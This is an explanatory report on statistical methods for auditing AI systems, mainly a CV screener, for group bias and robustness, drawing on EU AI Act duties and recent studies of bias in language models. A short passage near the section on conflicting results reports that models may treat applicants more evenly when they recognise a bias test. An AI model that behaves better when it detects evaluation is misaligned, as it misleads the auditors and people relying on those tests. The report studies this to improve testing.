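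The smallest groups pass by default, so the company should instead compare the interval with its tolerance. If the tolerance is 10 points, the result for the 40 women is undecided, because their true disadvantage could be zero or as much as 27 points.

### Borrowing information from larger groups

Partial pooling offers a compromise between judging a small group on its own data and ignoring it. The estimate for group *g* is a weighted average of its own rate *y*_g and the rate μ that larger, related groups would suggest:

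estimate = *w*_g × *y*_g + (1 − *w*_g) × μ, with *w*_g = τ²/(τ² + σ²/*n*_g)

Here τ is the typical difference between the true rates of related groups, σ² is the variance of individual decisions and *n*_g is the group's size. Suppose the screener had selected only 8 of the 40 women, or 20%, while the estimate based on group B as a whole was 33%. If related groups typically differ by 5 percentage points, the women's own data get a weight of 0.31, and the combined estimate is 29%. The margin of error shrinks from about 15 points to 8. For a group of 400, the weight would be 0.82, so pooling would change the estimate much less.

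Pooling gains precision by assuming that the small group resembles the others. If the screener treats older women in group B far worse than anyone else, pooling hides part of that difference. Pooling is useful for estimating many groups at once, but a provider should publish the unpooled figures too.

In a related approach, Ferrara and colleagues replaced the flat starting assumption with one based on the training data. For the group of two, one version gave a more believable interval of −24 to 4 points. However, this assumption reflects how often people in the group had high incomes in the training data, not how the model treats them. In hiring, it could carry past discrimination into the test.

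### Too many tests

A company that tests 20 groups at the 5% level has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64) of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent and no real differences exist. With all 107 groups, it would expect about five false alarms.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of 20 tests needs a p-value of at most 0.0025. Holm's method gives the same protection against even one false alarm but finds more real differences. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

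Benjamini and Hochberg's method instead keeps the expected share of false alarms among flagged results to at most 5%. The tester finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most *k* × 0.05/20, then flags that result and all those with smaller p-values. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence.

Suppose the five smallest of 20 p-values are as follows, and the rest are above 0.05:

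| p-value | Holm's limit | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0010 | 0.0025 | Flagged | 0.0025 | Flagged |
| 0.0026 | 0.00263 | Flagged | 0.0050 | Flagged |
| 0.0060 | 0.00278 | Not flagged | 0.0075 | Flagged |
| 0.0090 | 0.00294 | Not flagged | 0.0100 | Flagged |
| 0.0300 | 0.00313 | Not flagged | 0.0125 | Not flagged |

The company would flag all five groups without a correction, but only the first with Bonferroni's. For internal testing, Benjamini and Hochberg's method seems the better choice, because investigating a false alarm does less harm than missing a group that the screener disadvantages. Holm's method suits an authority that intends to accuse a provider publicly. Ferrara and colleagues test each group at 5% without any correction, so an auditor who applies their procedure to many groups needs to add one.

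Corrections for multiple testing create a loophole if a provider only has to find no significant difference. The provider can add dozens of irrelevant groups, which raises the standard of evidence until a real gap is no longer significant. Equivalence tests close this loophole because they need no correction when a screener must pass for every group. An unacceptable screener exceeds the tolerance for at least one group and has at most a 5% chance of passing that group's test. But an acceptable screener may also fail. With 20 independent tests that each have 80% power, it would pass all of them only about 1% of the time. A provider therefore has good reason to choose its groups carefully and collect enough data for each.

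### Searching for badly served subgroups

Testers may not know which groups to compare. A screener could work badly for applicants under 23 while the company compares only those under 40 with those over 40. Programs can search the data for such groups.

Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, adapts a method that psychometricians use to find exam questions that are unfairly hard for some test takers. For each characteristic, such as age, the program sorts the cases and keeps a running total of how far each error lies from the average error:

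*W*(*t*) = 1/(σ√*n*) × Σ (from *i* = 1 to *nt*) (*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)

*R*ᵢ is the prediction minus the true value for the *i*-th case in the sorted order, *R̄* is the average of these errors and σ is their standard deviation. If the model errs in the same way at every age, the total fluctuates around zero. If it scores young people too low, the total falls until the age where the problem stops. For a single characteristic, a total more than 1.358 from zero is significant at the 5% level. The program splits the data at the point where the total is furthest from zero and searches each part again, using a Bonferroni correction for the number of characteristics. A similar total of squared errors finds groups whose scores are unreliable but not consistently too high or too low.

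Debelak tested this on simulated essay scores from 1 to 4, with individual errors that had a standard deviation of about 0.5. Each dataset contained five yes-or-no characteristics, only one of which affected the errors. Debelak simulated 1,000 datasets for each combination of sample size and effect. The table compares FairTree with a variant based on permutation tests and with SliceLine, an earlier search program that Debelak tuned to be more sensitive.

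| Essays | FairTree: false alarms | FairTree: power at a 0.2-point difference | Permutation variant: power | SliceLine: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 11% | 6% | 94% |
| 200 | 3% | 43% | 6% | 76% |
| 500 | 3% | 94% | 9% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 100% | 17% | 3% |

With its default setting, SliceLine found nothing in any of these datasets. FairTree did clearly better, but it still often misses problems affecting small minorities. In samples of 500 with a difference of 0.25 points, it detected the problem 91% of the time when the disadvantaged group had 100 members, but only 32% of the time when it had 50. A difference of 0.25 points is large, about half the spread of individual errors, and would correspond to a gap of roughly 20 percentage points for the CV screener.

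FairTree also handled combinations of characteristics well. When the simulated model penalised only boys who wrote on one topic, it found the problem in every dataset. It did worse when two characteristics were correlated. In one scenario, the model penalised a topic that one sex chose more often, and FairTree always flagged a problem but identified the right cause only 66% of the time. A company that acted on a wrong result might correct for sex when the problem was the topic.

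Debelak recommends FairTree as an exploratory tool. A search picks out the most extreme group in the data, and part of that group's disadvantage is usually due to chance. The company should therefore test any group it finds on a fresh sample before it changes the screener or reports a gap.

### Permission to use sensitive data

All of these methods require the company to know who belongs to which group. CVs often reveal sex and approximate age, but rarely ethnicity or disability. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* reproduces the legal list of sensitive data, which includes ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation but not sex or age. The company can therefore test for differences by sex and age under ordinary data protection rules, but for ethnicity and most disabilities it needs the exception for bias testing in Article 4a.

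The text in the Official Journal of the European Union requires pseudonymisation and state-of-the-art security, in addition to the limits on necessity, access and storage described in the first section. The company must also record why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough. The Omnibus extended the permission to process sensitive data to providers and deployers of AI systems that are not high-risk, but does not require them to test for bias. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities recommended in January 2026 that such processing be limited to what is strictly necessary. The final law contains that condition.

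Two of the conditions could make testing harder. An employer that asks applicants about their ethnicity under this exception apparently cannot pass the answers to the vendor of its screener, because sharing the data is banned. The duty to delete the data may force the company to collect new data to test the next version. The article also doesn't require applicants to answer. If people who expect discrimination are less likely to disclose their ethnicity, the sample will be smaller and may be unrepresentative.

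### Guessing the group from names and addresses

US lenders face a stricter rule, because the law generally bars them from asking about race except for mortgages. Regulators and researchers have instead estimated it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname *s* and area *g*:

P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) / Σ P(*r*′ | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*′)

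The sum covers all groups *r*′. Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname belong to group B and the rest to group A, and that 4% of group B and 1% of group A live in the applicant's area. The probability that the applicant belongs to group B is then 0.012/(0.012 + 0.007), or 63%. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group, an assumption that fails when relatives live near each other.

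Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, measured how much such guesses distort a gap. They took 1.85 million voters in North Carolina who had stated their own race and assigned each the average car insurance premium for their postcode, age group and sex. They then guessed each voter's race from first name, surname and address. The guesses labelled only 65% of Black voters as Black and 32% as white. The table shows how much higher each group's average monthly premium was than that of white voters:

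| Group | Stated race | Guessed race | Effect of mislabelling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $3.42 | $1.71 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $3.32 | $2.52 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.77 | $1.68 |

The last column shows what would have happened if each voter had paid the average premium of their true group and only the labels had been wrong. About 22% of the people labelled Black were white, and their lower premiums reduced the measured gap. In the actual data, the errors also depended on where people lived. The guesses probably identify Black voters more reliably in mostly Black areas, and if premiums are higher there, the measured gap grows. For Black voters, this effect outweighed the reduction from mislabelling, and the guesses overstated the gap by 29%. Adjusting for age, sex, and local income, poverty and unemployment did not remove the error.

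The exact figures will not carry over to hiring. Premiums in this study varied by postcode, and the guesses also used location, so errors and outcomes were unusually closely linked. If the CV screener ignored addresses, dilution would matter more. If the error rates were those for Black voters and mislabelling were unrelated to the screener's decisions, its 17-point gap in selection rates would appear as 11 points, and its ratio of 0.66 as 0.77.

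*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves with counterexamples that a system can treat the guessed groups equally but the real ones unequally. BISG is harder to use in Europe, because it relies on US census tables and some European countries do not record ethnicity in their censuses. An inferred ethnic origin probably also counts as sensitive data, so Article 4a would still apply to providers that guess it. But evidence of errors in the guesses could help a provider show that it needs the real data.

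### Stating only what the data can prove

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, show that proxies such as names and addresses generally cannot determine the gap between groups, even with unlimited data. One dataset contains the decisions and the proxies, and another contains the proxies and the groups. Many different gaps are consistent with both, so Kallus, Mao and Zhou calculate the full range.

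Simple arithmetic gives the range of possible selection rates for a group. Suppose *n* applicants share the same proxy value, *s* of them were selected and *b* belong to group B. The number of selected applicants from group B must lie between max(0, *s* + *b* − *n*) and min(*s*, *b*). Adding up these limits over all proxy values, then dividing by the total size of group B, gives the range for its selection rate.

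Suppose a proxy divides the company's 2,000 applicants into two sets:

| Proxy value | Applicants | In group B | Selected | Selected from group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably group B | 300 | 285 | 95 | 80 to 95 |
| Probably group A | 1,700 | 115 | 837 | 0 to 115 |
| Total | 2,000 | 400 | 932 | 80 to 210 |

Group B's selection rate could be from 20% to 52.5%. It could be 33 points below group A's or 7 points above it, so the company cannot tell which group the screener favours. The proxy is fairly good, since 95% of the people it assigns to group B belong there, but it misses 115 of the group's members.

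A better proxy can show whether group B is disadvantaged. If the first set had 385 applicants, with 380 from group B and 127 selected, the gap would have to be between 12 and 20 points. The company could then report a disadvantage for group B without knowing any individual's ethnicity. It would still have to add a margin for sampling error and check that the group shares, which usually come from a census, also hold for its applicants.

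Kallus and colleagues can narrow the range by assuming, for example, that selection rates change only gradually between similar proxy values. Other researchers derive upper limits on gaps in error rates from the proxy's accuracy, according to *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025). In a conformity file, a range that includes zero is better than a single figure from guessed labels because it shows the uncertainty that the single figure would hide. If the range is too wide to be useful, the company can ask applicants for their data under Article 4a or run matched-pair experiments, which need no recorded group data.

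## Experiments that change only a person's protected characteristic

In a matched-pair experiment, testers submit the same application twice and change only what it reveals about the person's group. The company could take 1,000 real CVs, submit each one under a name typical of group A and again under a name typical of group B, and compare the screener's decisions. In lending, testers might change the ethnicity stated in a loan file, and in medicine the sex stated in a patient's notes. The company doesn't need to know who is qualified or which group the real applicants belong to, because it compares each CV only with its own copy.

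Researchers first used this method on human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that fictitious applicants with typically White names got 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names in a 2004 US experiment. A later experiment with about 83,000 applications to large firms still found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

### McNemar's test

Suppose the 1,000 pairs gave these invented results:

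| | Selected under name B | Rejected under name B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected under name A | 440 | 60 |
| Rejected under name A | 35 | 465 |

The screener treated 905 CVs the same way under both names. McNemar's test ignores them and uses only the 95 pairs with different decisions. If the name made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to favour A or B. With *b* = 60 and *c* = 35, the test statistic is

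*z* = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*) = 25/√95 = 2.56

This gives a p-value of about 0.01. Gao and colleagues use a slightly more cautious version, which would give 0.014. The gap in selection rates is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, or 2.5 percentage points, and its 95% interval is

(*b* − *c*)/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*

or about 0.6 to 4.4 points. Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the company had put A names on 1,000 CVs and B names on 1,000 different ones, the same selection rates would have given a p-value of 0.26, because chance differences between the CVs could easily explain a gap of 2.5 points.

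McNemar's test can miss biases that cancel out. If the screener had preferred A in 50 pairs and B in another 50, the gap would be zero, even though changing the name changed the decision for 100 CVs. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, the small model Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers in 15% of pairs, but the gap between groups was only 3 percentage points. The company should therefore also report the flip rate, the share of pairs with different decisions, which is 9.5% in the example.

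Some of those flips may be random rather than caused by the name. *Instability Floors* (2026) found that language models acting as clinical agents changed their action 2.5% to 23.7% of the time when the same case was run again, depending on the model. Random changes inflate the flip rate, but they should favour A and B equally often, so they make a real gap harder to detect without creating one. The company can measure the rate of random flips by submitting each CV twice under the same name.

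The comparison with this baseline is easy to get wrong because the range of scores tends to grow with the number of scores compared. Even without any bias, the range of six random draws is on average about 2.25 times that of two. In an early draft of *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) compared the range of scores across six groups with the difference between two identical runs, and interpreted the ratio of about 2.4 as substantial bias.

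### Is any tolerance defensible?

The 90% interval for the screener's gap runs from 0.9 to 4.1 points, so the screener easily passes an equivalence test with a tolerance of 10 points. It also has a detectable bias against people with group B names. If it handles 50,000 applications a year and a fifth come from group B, a gap of 2.5 points means about 250 fewer selections for that group each year.

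A tolerance of 10 points makes some sense when a company compares real groups, whose members may differ in experience or skills. In a matched pair, the qualifications are identical, so they cannot explain any of the gap. A gap caused by the name alone is also evidence of direct discrimination. For most protected characteristics, EU law allows only narrow exceptions to the ban on direct discrimination, with no exception for small effects.

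There are still reasons to allow some tolerance. No finite test can show that a gap is exactly zero, and the recruiters whom the screener replaces may be more biased. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, set tolerances for each metric, including a 5% limit on the flip rate. In their demonstration, one change in scores was statistically significant but within tolerance. The invented screener would exceed their limit on flips but stay within a 10-point limit on the gap.

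Imprecise measurement seems to be the only good reason to allow a tolerance for matched pairs, and the tolerance should be far below 10 points. With a 1-point tolerance and the present flip rate, the company would need about 8,100 pairs to have an 80% chance of passing if there is no real gap. That is feasible because the pairs need no human judgments. The company should fix the cause of any gap it detects, even one within tolerance. If the gap comes from names, it can start by deleting them before the CVs go to the screener.

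### Language models as recruiters

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) describes an influential early test of models that turn CVs and job descriptions into numbers and measure how well they match. The test varied 120 first names and used three open models (University of Washington, 2024). GeekWire's *AI overwhelmingly prefers white and male job candidates* reports that the models favoured White names 85% of the time and female names 11%. These figures measure how often the models favoured a group, so even a tiny but consistent advantage could produce them.

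Gao and colleagues measured the size of the gap by asking 14 models whether to call back fictitious applicants for real US job adverts. They used 24,024 pairs per model for race and, in 13 of the models, twice as many for gender. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | White minus Black names | Male minus female names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 points | +1.92 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 points | −2.12 points |
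| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 points | −0.18 points |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 points | −0.03 points (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 points (not significant) | +0.11 points (not significant) |

GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured White or male applicants. The largest gaps in the other direction were 3.0 points for Black names, in Llama 3.1 8B, and 5.8 points for female names, in Claude 3 Haiku. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in training after 2023 reversed the bias. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from before 2024. They also point out that a gap in either direction violates equal treatment. Every model in the study would have passed a test that allowed gaps of up to 10 points.

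Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even less bias in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They sent 40,726 requests about jobs, loans and emergency patients, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. For hiring decisions, the 95% interval for the gap between Black and White names was within half a point of zero. However, they used only 12 basic profiles for each use.

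### Loans and pain treatment

The largest gaps come from *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a lending study that changed the neighbourhood instead of the name. The study took 8,373 real US mortgage applications from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents and paired each with a copy set in a mostly White area of similar relative income in the same metropolitan region. Four small open models decided whether to approve each loan, using a prompt that included the percentage of minority residents.

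Three models rejected the minority-area version significantly more often. For Hispanic areas in New York, Llama 3.1 8B rejected 55% of these applications but 34% of the copies. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably narrow the gap and sometimes widened it. The fourth model, Mistral 7B, showed almost no gap in decisions, but when it rejected both versions, it usually gave more reasons for the minority-area one. Lenders had already turned down all the original applications, so the rejection rates may not hold for ordinary borrowers. The study still gives lenders a reason to test neighbourhoods as well as names.

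*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models on descriptions of patients in pain that varied the patient's race and sex, either stated or implied by a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons in the main study was significant after correction, and differences in the models' pain ratings were within one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids was much weaker. A smaller study with six cases could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, so a provider that tolerates differences of at most 10 percentage points would have to treat that result as inconclusive.

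Other medical tests did find bias. Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times more often for some LGBTQIA+ groups than for other patients with the same clinical information. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models, one of which, Qwen, suggested that women had less need for pain medication. Young and Matthews also tested Qwen models, but with different cases and prompts.

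### Why the results conflict

Results differ partly because testers give the models different tasks. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs and asked five models to estimate salaries. Every model gave men higher average estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8%, whereas most of the newer models tested by Gao and colleagues favoured women for callbacks. A company that uses one model for both tasks would need to test it on both.

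Forcing a model to choose between two equal candidates can make it look biased when it isn't. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, compared CVs with different cultural backgrounds and did not allow ties. The ratio of selection rates was 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. Once they allowed ties, seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of pairs equal. Under forced choice, the models had mostly picked whichever candidate came first.

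Realistic detail can bring out a bias that a simple test misses. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found little bias in several models when they used short prompts. After they added a company description or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female applicants. The models' explanations sounded neutral, so reading them would not have exposed the bias. A provider therefore needs to run the paired applications through the finished product, with the prompts and job adverts that its customers will use.

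Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people requesting financial help. The racial gap was $36 when the requests differed only in the name, and $121 when Lukk disguised the test by also varying the people's circumstances. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models described side-by-side comparisons of identical applications as bias tests 89% of the time without any hint. The models ranked all these applications equally, but they did the same when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties do not prove that they were hiding a preference. For a screener that reads one CV at a time, the company can make recognition less likely by mixing the copies with ordinary applications.

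### What a change of name leaves out

A name swap holds schooling, career history and wording constant, so it cannot detect bias that works through them. Suppose the screener rejects everyone with a two-year career gap. It would treat Anna and Martin identically in every matched pair, yet reject more women if women take more parental leave. The company can find this kind of indirect discrimination only by comparing the screener's results for real groups of women and men.

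Deleting names doesn't remove all information about a person's background. Chen and Xiao kept names and languages out of the comparison and varied only the community activities and interests in 620 CVs. Models identified the intended background 76% of the time on average, and always when the clues were strong. Yet their scores differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100 between minority and Anglo-Australian versions. Karvonen and Marks did find bias when they added only membership in a college's alumni network, comparing historically Black colleges with mostly White ones.

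Testers can also vary such details, but this makes it harder to tell what caused the difference. Keita and colleagues gave the male CVs words such as "decisive" and the female ones words such as "empathetic". In a follow-up on 300 CVs, they varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the salary gap, and the wording accounted for the rest.

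Morla and colleagues found that models also inferred social class from names chosen to indicate race, and Young and Matthews add that names can suggest age and region. One apparent pattern in their results came from a single name. Using many names per group prevents one unusual name from determining the result, but it does not separate ethnicity from class if most of the names suggest both. The company could include names that suggest different social classes within each group.

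Even a varied set of names tests only one way of revealing a person's group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They indicated the user's race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. Names usually produced little difference between the responses to Black and White users, while dialect and explicit statements often produced a larger one. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, even the direction of the difference depended on the cue.

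### Individual and counterfactual fairness

Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly. In 2012, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues expressed this as a limit on how much two people's treatment may differ:

*D*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

Here *d* measures how different applicants *x* and *y* are for the purposes of the job, and *D* measures how differently the screener *f* treats them. Someone has to choose *d*, for example by deciding whether two years of sales experience are equivalent to a business degree. Matched pairs avoid this choice, because two CVs that differ only in the name should have a distance of zero. Every flip caused by the name violates individual fairness, even if the flips cancel out across groups.

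Counterfactual fairness asks whether a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group. Kusner and colleagues proposed it in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). For an applicant with characteristics *x* from group *a*, the condition is

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = *y* | X = *x*, A = *a*) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = *y* | X = *x*, A = *a*)

for every possible decision *y* and every other group *a*′. Ŷ is the decision, and U stands for background factors that group membership does not affect. The notation A←a′ means setting the person's group to *a*′ and recalculating everything that depends on it, which could include their schooling and work experience as well as their name. As Morla and colleagues acknowledge, a name swap does not do this.

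The recalculation requires a causal model, a set of equations for how each characteristic affects the others. Suppose an applicant from group B has six years of experience, and the screener selects people with at least seven. One analyst assumes that discrimination reduces the experience of group B members by a year on average. In that model, the same person would have had seven years in group A and been selected, so the analyst concludes that the screener is unfair. Another analyst assumes that group membership does not affect experience, and finds no unfairness. The screener passes the name-swap test under either assumption. The company's data may not show which assumption is correct, because a difference in average experience could also come from age or from who chose to apply.

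Kohler-Hausmann, Hu, Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that counterfactuals about race make sense, according to *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022). If a person's race partly consists of how society has treated them, it is unclear who the "same person" of another race would be. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) argues that a decision can be fair without being counterfactually fair, and *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that counterfactual fairness is largely equivalent to equal selection rates, which a company can check without a causal model.

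A provider that claims counterfactual fairness should publish its causal assumptions and show how the result changes under plausible alternatives. Otherwise, it could choose the second analyst's model and declare the screener fair without changing it.

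## Robustness tests with altered inputs

An applicant may send the same CV as a clean PDF, a crooked scan or a phone photo. The format has nothing to do with the applicant's qualifications, so it should not affect the decision. Testers can check this the same way they check the effect of names, by altering the input and comparing the decisions. The conclusions they can draw depend on which of three questions they ask.

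| Question | How testers approach it | Duty under Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| How often does random disturbance cause a failure? | Corruption tests and statistical estimates | Robustness |
| Can someone cause a failure on purpose? | Attacks | Cybersecurity |
| Is a failure possible at all within certain limits? | Mathematical proof | None |

*Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers, lists the AI-specific attacks that fall under the cybersecurity duty, including altered inputs, tampering with the training data and stealing the model. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, translate the article into practical checks. They suggest stress tests and deliberately injected faults to check reliability, and red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail, to check resistance to attacks. They do not list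 mathematical proof, though a provider could offer one as evidence for either duty.

While the European standards on robustness are unfinished, providers can use the international ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. The first part gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods, the second explains how to use formal methods, and a third covers statistical methods. Following the series does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because the Commission has not cited it as a harmonised standard.

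### Corruption tests

In a corruption test, the tester damages ordinary inputs in realistic ways and measures how much performance drops. The best-known example for images is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five strengths. For each kind *c*, the tester adds up the system's error rates *E* over the five strengths *s* and divides by the same sum for an old reference network:

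CE(*c*) = Σ *E*(*s*, *c*) / Σ *E*_ref(*s*, *c*)

The system's score is the average over all 15 kinds. This is convenient for comparing research models, but a provider needs weights that fit the setting where its system will be used. Fog never occurs in an X-ray, and blurred images may occur daily in one hospital and rarely in another.

For the CV screener, realistic damage includes typing errors, missing sections and columns that the file reader mixes up. Suppose the company simulates the errors software makes when reading a poor scan in its 2,000 applications, and that 84 correct decisions become wrong while 40 wrong ones become correct. The screener's errors would rise from 392 (19.6%) to 436 (21.8%). McNemar's test applies because the screener judges each application twice, once in its original form and once with the simulated errors. The 95% interval for the increase runs from 1.1 to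 3.3 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

As with name swaps, the company should also report the flip rate, which is 6.2% here (124 applications). It should keep some kinds of damage out of training and use them only for the test. Otherwise, the screener may perform well on simulated scans but poorly on real ones.

Robustness tests should also cover faults in the surrounding software. If the file reader crashes and passes on an empty page, a badly designed screener will reject the applicant for having no experience. The company can give the screener empty, truncated and unreadable files and check that every one goes to a recruiter.

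### Estimating rare failures from a normal curve

Counting failures takes many runs when they are rare. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, propose a method that needs fewer, because it also measures how close each disturbed input comes to causing a failure. It works as follows:

1. The tester takes one input, such as an image, and makes perhaps 1,000 randomly disturbed copies. No pixel may change by more than a fixed amount ε.
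2. The system classifies each copy, and the tester records the highest score it gives to any wrong answer.
3. The tester checks whether these scores follow a normal curve, using the Anderson–Darling test, which is sensitive to the extremes. If they don't, the tester applies a Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each score *x* with (*x*^λ − 1)/λ for a suitable λ, and checks again. If the scores still don't fit, the method gives no result.
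4. The tester calculates how much of the fitted curve lies above a threshold *t*. With mean μ and standard deviation σ, the estimated probability of failure is 1 − Φ((*t* − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

In one of Levy and Katz's examples, the wrong-answer scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold was 0.6, about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. Roughly 4% of the curve lies beyond that point, so the image gets a robustness score of about 96%.

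This score makes the system look much more robust than it is. The system's confidence scores for all possible answers add up to 1, so a wrong answer that scores above 0.5 must beat the right one. On the fitted curve, that happens for about 49% of the disturbed copies. The method doesn't count most of these mistakes because the system's confidence in them is below 60%. Levy and Katz justify this threshold by assuming that a safety-critical system will warn its operator when its confidence is low. A CV screener that only selects or rejects gives no such warning, so its provider would have to count every wrong decision.

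The method also relies on scores following a normal distribution, which they often don't. In the test set of 10,000 small images, fewer than 13% had normally distributed scores before the transformation. After the transformation, the method gave a result for 82% of cases in one experiment and 90% in another. An average over those cases excludes the images for which the method gave no result, and nobody knows whether those images are more fragile than the rest.

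### From single inputs to a whole category

A provider needs to know about more than one image. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, draw a sample of inputs from a category, discard those the system misclassifies, run RoMA on each of the others and average the results. They then use Hoeffding's inequality to limit the error of the average. For *n* independent values that all lie between 0 and 1, the probability that the average overestimates the true mean by at least *m* is no higher than

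exp(−2*nm*²)

Researchers tested an image classifier with 100 images per category. Robustness scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes. They calculated that the chance of a score being off by more than 5 percentage points was below 0.16% for every category.

However, for 100 values between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of a 5-point error in one direction at up to 61%. Levy and colleagues obtained their much lower figures by assuming that all values lie within five standard deviations of the average. They estimated the standard deviation from the sample, but the inequality requires limits that are certain to hold. With the full range from 0 to 1, 99% confidence in a 5-point margin would require about 920 images per category, and that margin would still be ten times the estimated failure rate for cats. Another weakness of the aeroplane score is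 that all the images in its sample showed one airliner model, the Airbus A320-200.

### Checking the estimates against exact counts

An algorithm called Exact Count can calculate the true failure rate of very small networks by dividing the range of inputs into smaller and smaller regions. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, compared it with RoMA on six artificial networks. The true failure rates ranged from 10.6% to 95.4%, and RoMA's estimates were all within 1 percentage point of them. On five aircraft collision-avoidance networks with about 300 neurons each, Exact Count had not finished after 24 hours, while RoMA took less than 16 minutes.

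This is decent evidence that RoMA works for common failures, but those are easy to measure without it. A tester who counted failures among 10,000 random inputs would have a margin of error of at most 1 percentage point for any of the six networks. The normal curve is only useful for failures too rare to measure by counting, and the comparison didn't include any of those.

### A certificate for one failure in a billion

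*Bounding the Black Box*, which one of RoMA's developers co-wrote, describes a certification scheme that relies on RoMA and gRoMA. The authority sets the acceptable failure rate and the range of disturbances, and the provider uses these methods to show that the system does not exceed that failure rate. The main example is the camera software of an automatic emergency brake, to which the paper applies aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours.

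The scheme divides this limit among different disturbances. If a share ω*ᵢ* of the operating time involves disturbance *i*, the total failure rate is roughly

*P* ≈ Σ ω*ᵢ* × P(failure | disturbance *i*)

For the brake, the disturbances are glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. The same sum works for a CV screener. If 5% of CVs were poor scans and 3% of those led to a wrong decision that a clean copy would have avoided, poor scans would contribute 0.15%. If 20% had an unusual layout and 2% of those failed in the same way, they would contribute 0.4%, for a total of 0.55%. The company could check a limit of 1% by counting failures among a few thousand disturbed CVs, without assuming a normal distribution.

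Verifying a failure rate of one in a billion by counting failures requires ln(100)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, samples for 99% confidence under Hoeffding's inequality. At 1,000 images per second, that would take 73 million years. The rule for tests without any failures requires about 4.6 billion samples, which would take 53 days. To avoid needing so many samples, the certificate has to assume that the scores are normally distributed. Under that assumption, one in a billion corresponds to six standard deviations above the mean, whereas the highest of 1,000 scores is typically just over three standard deviations above it.

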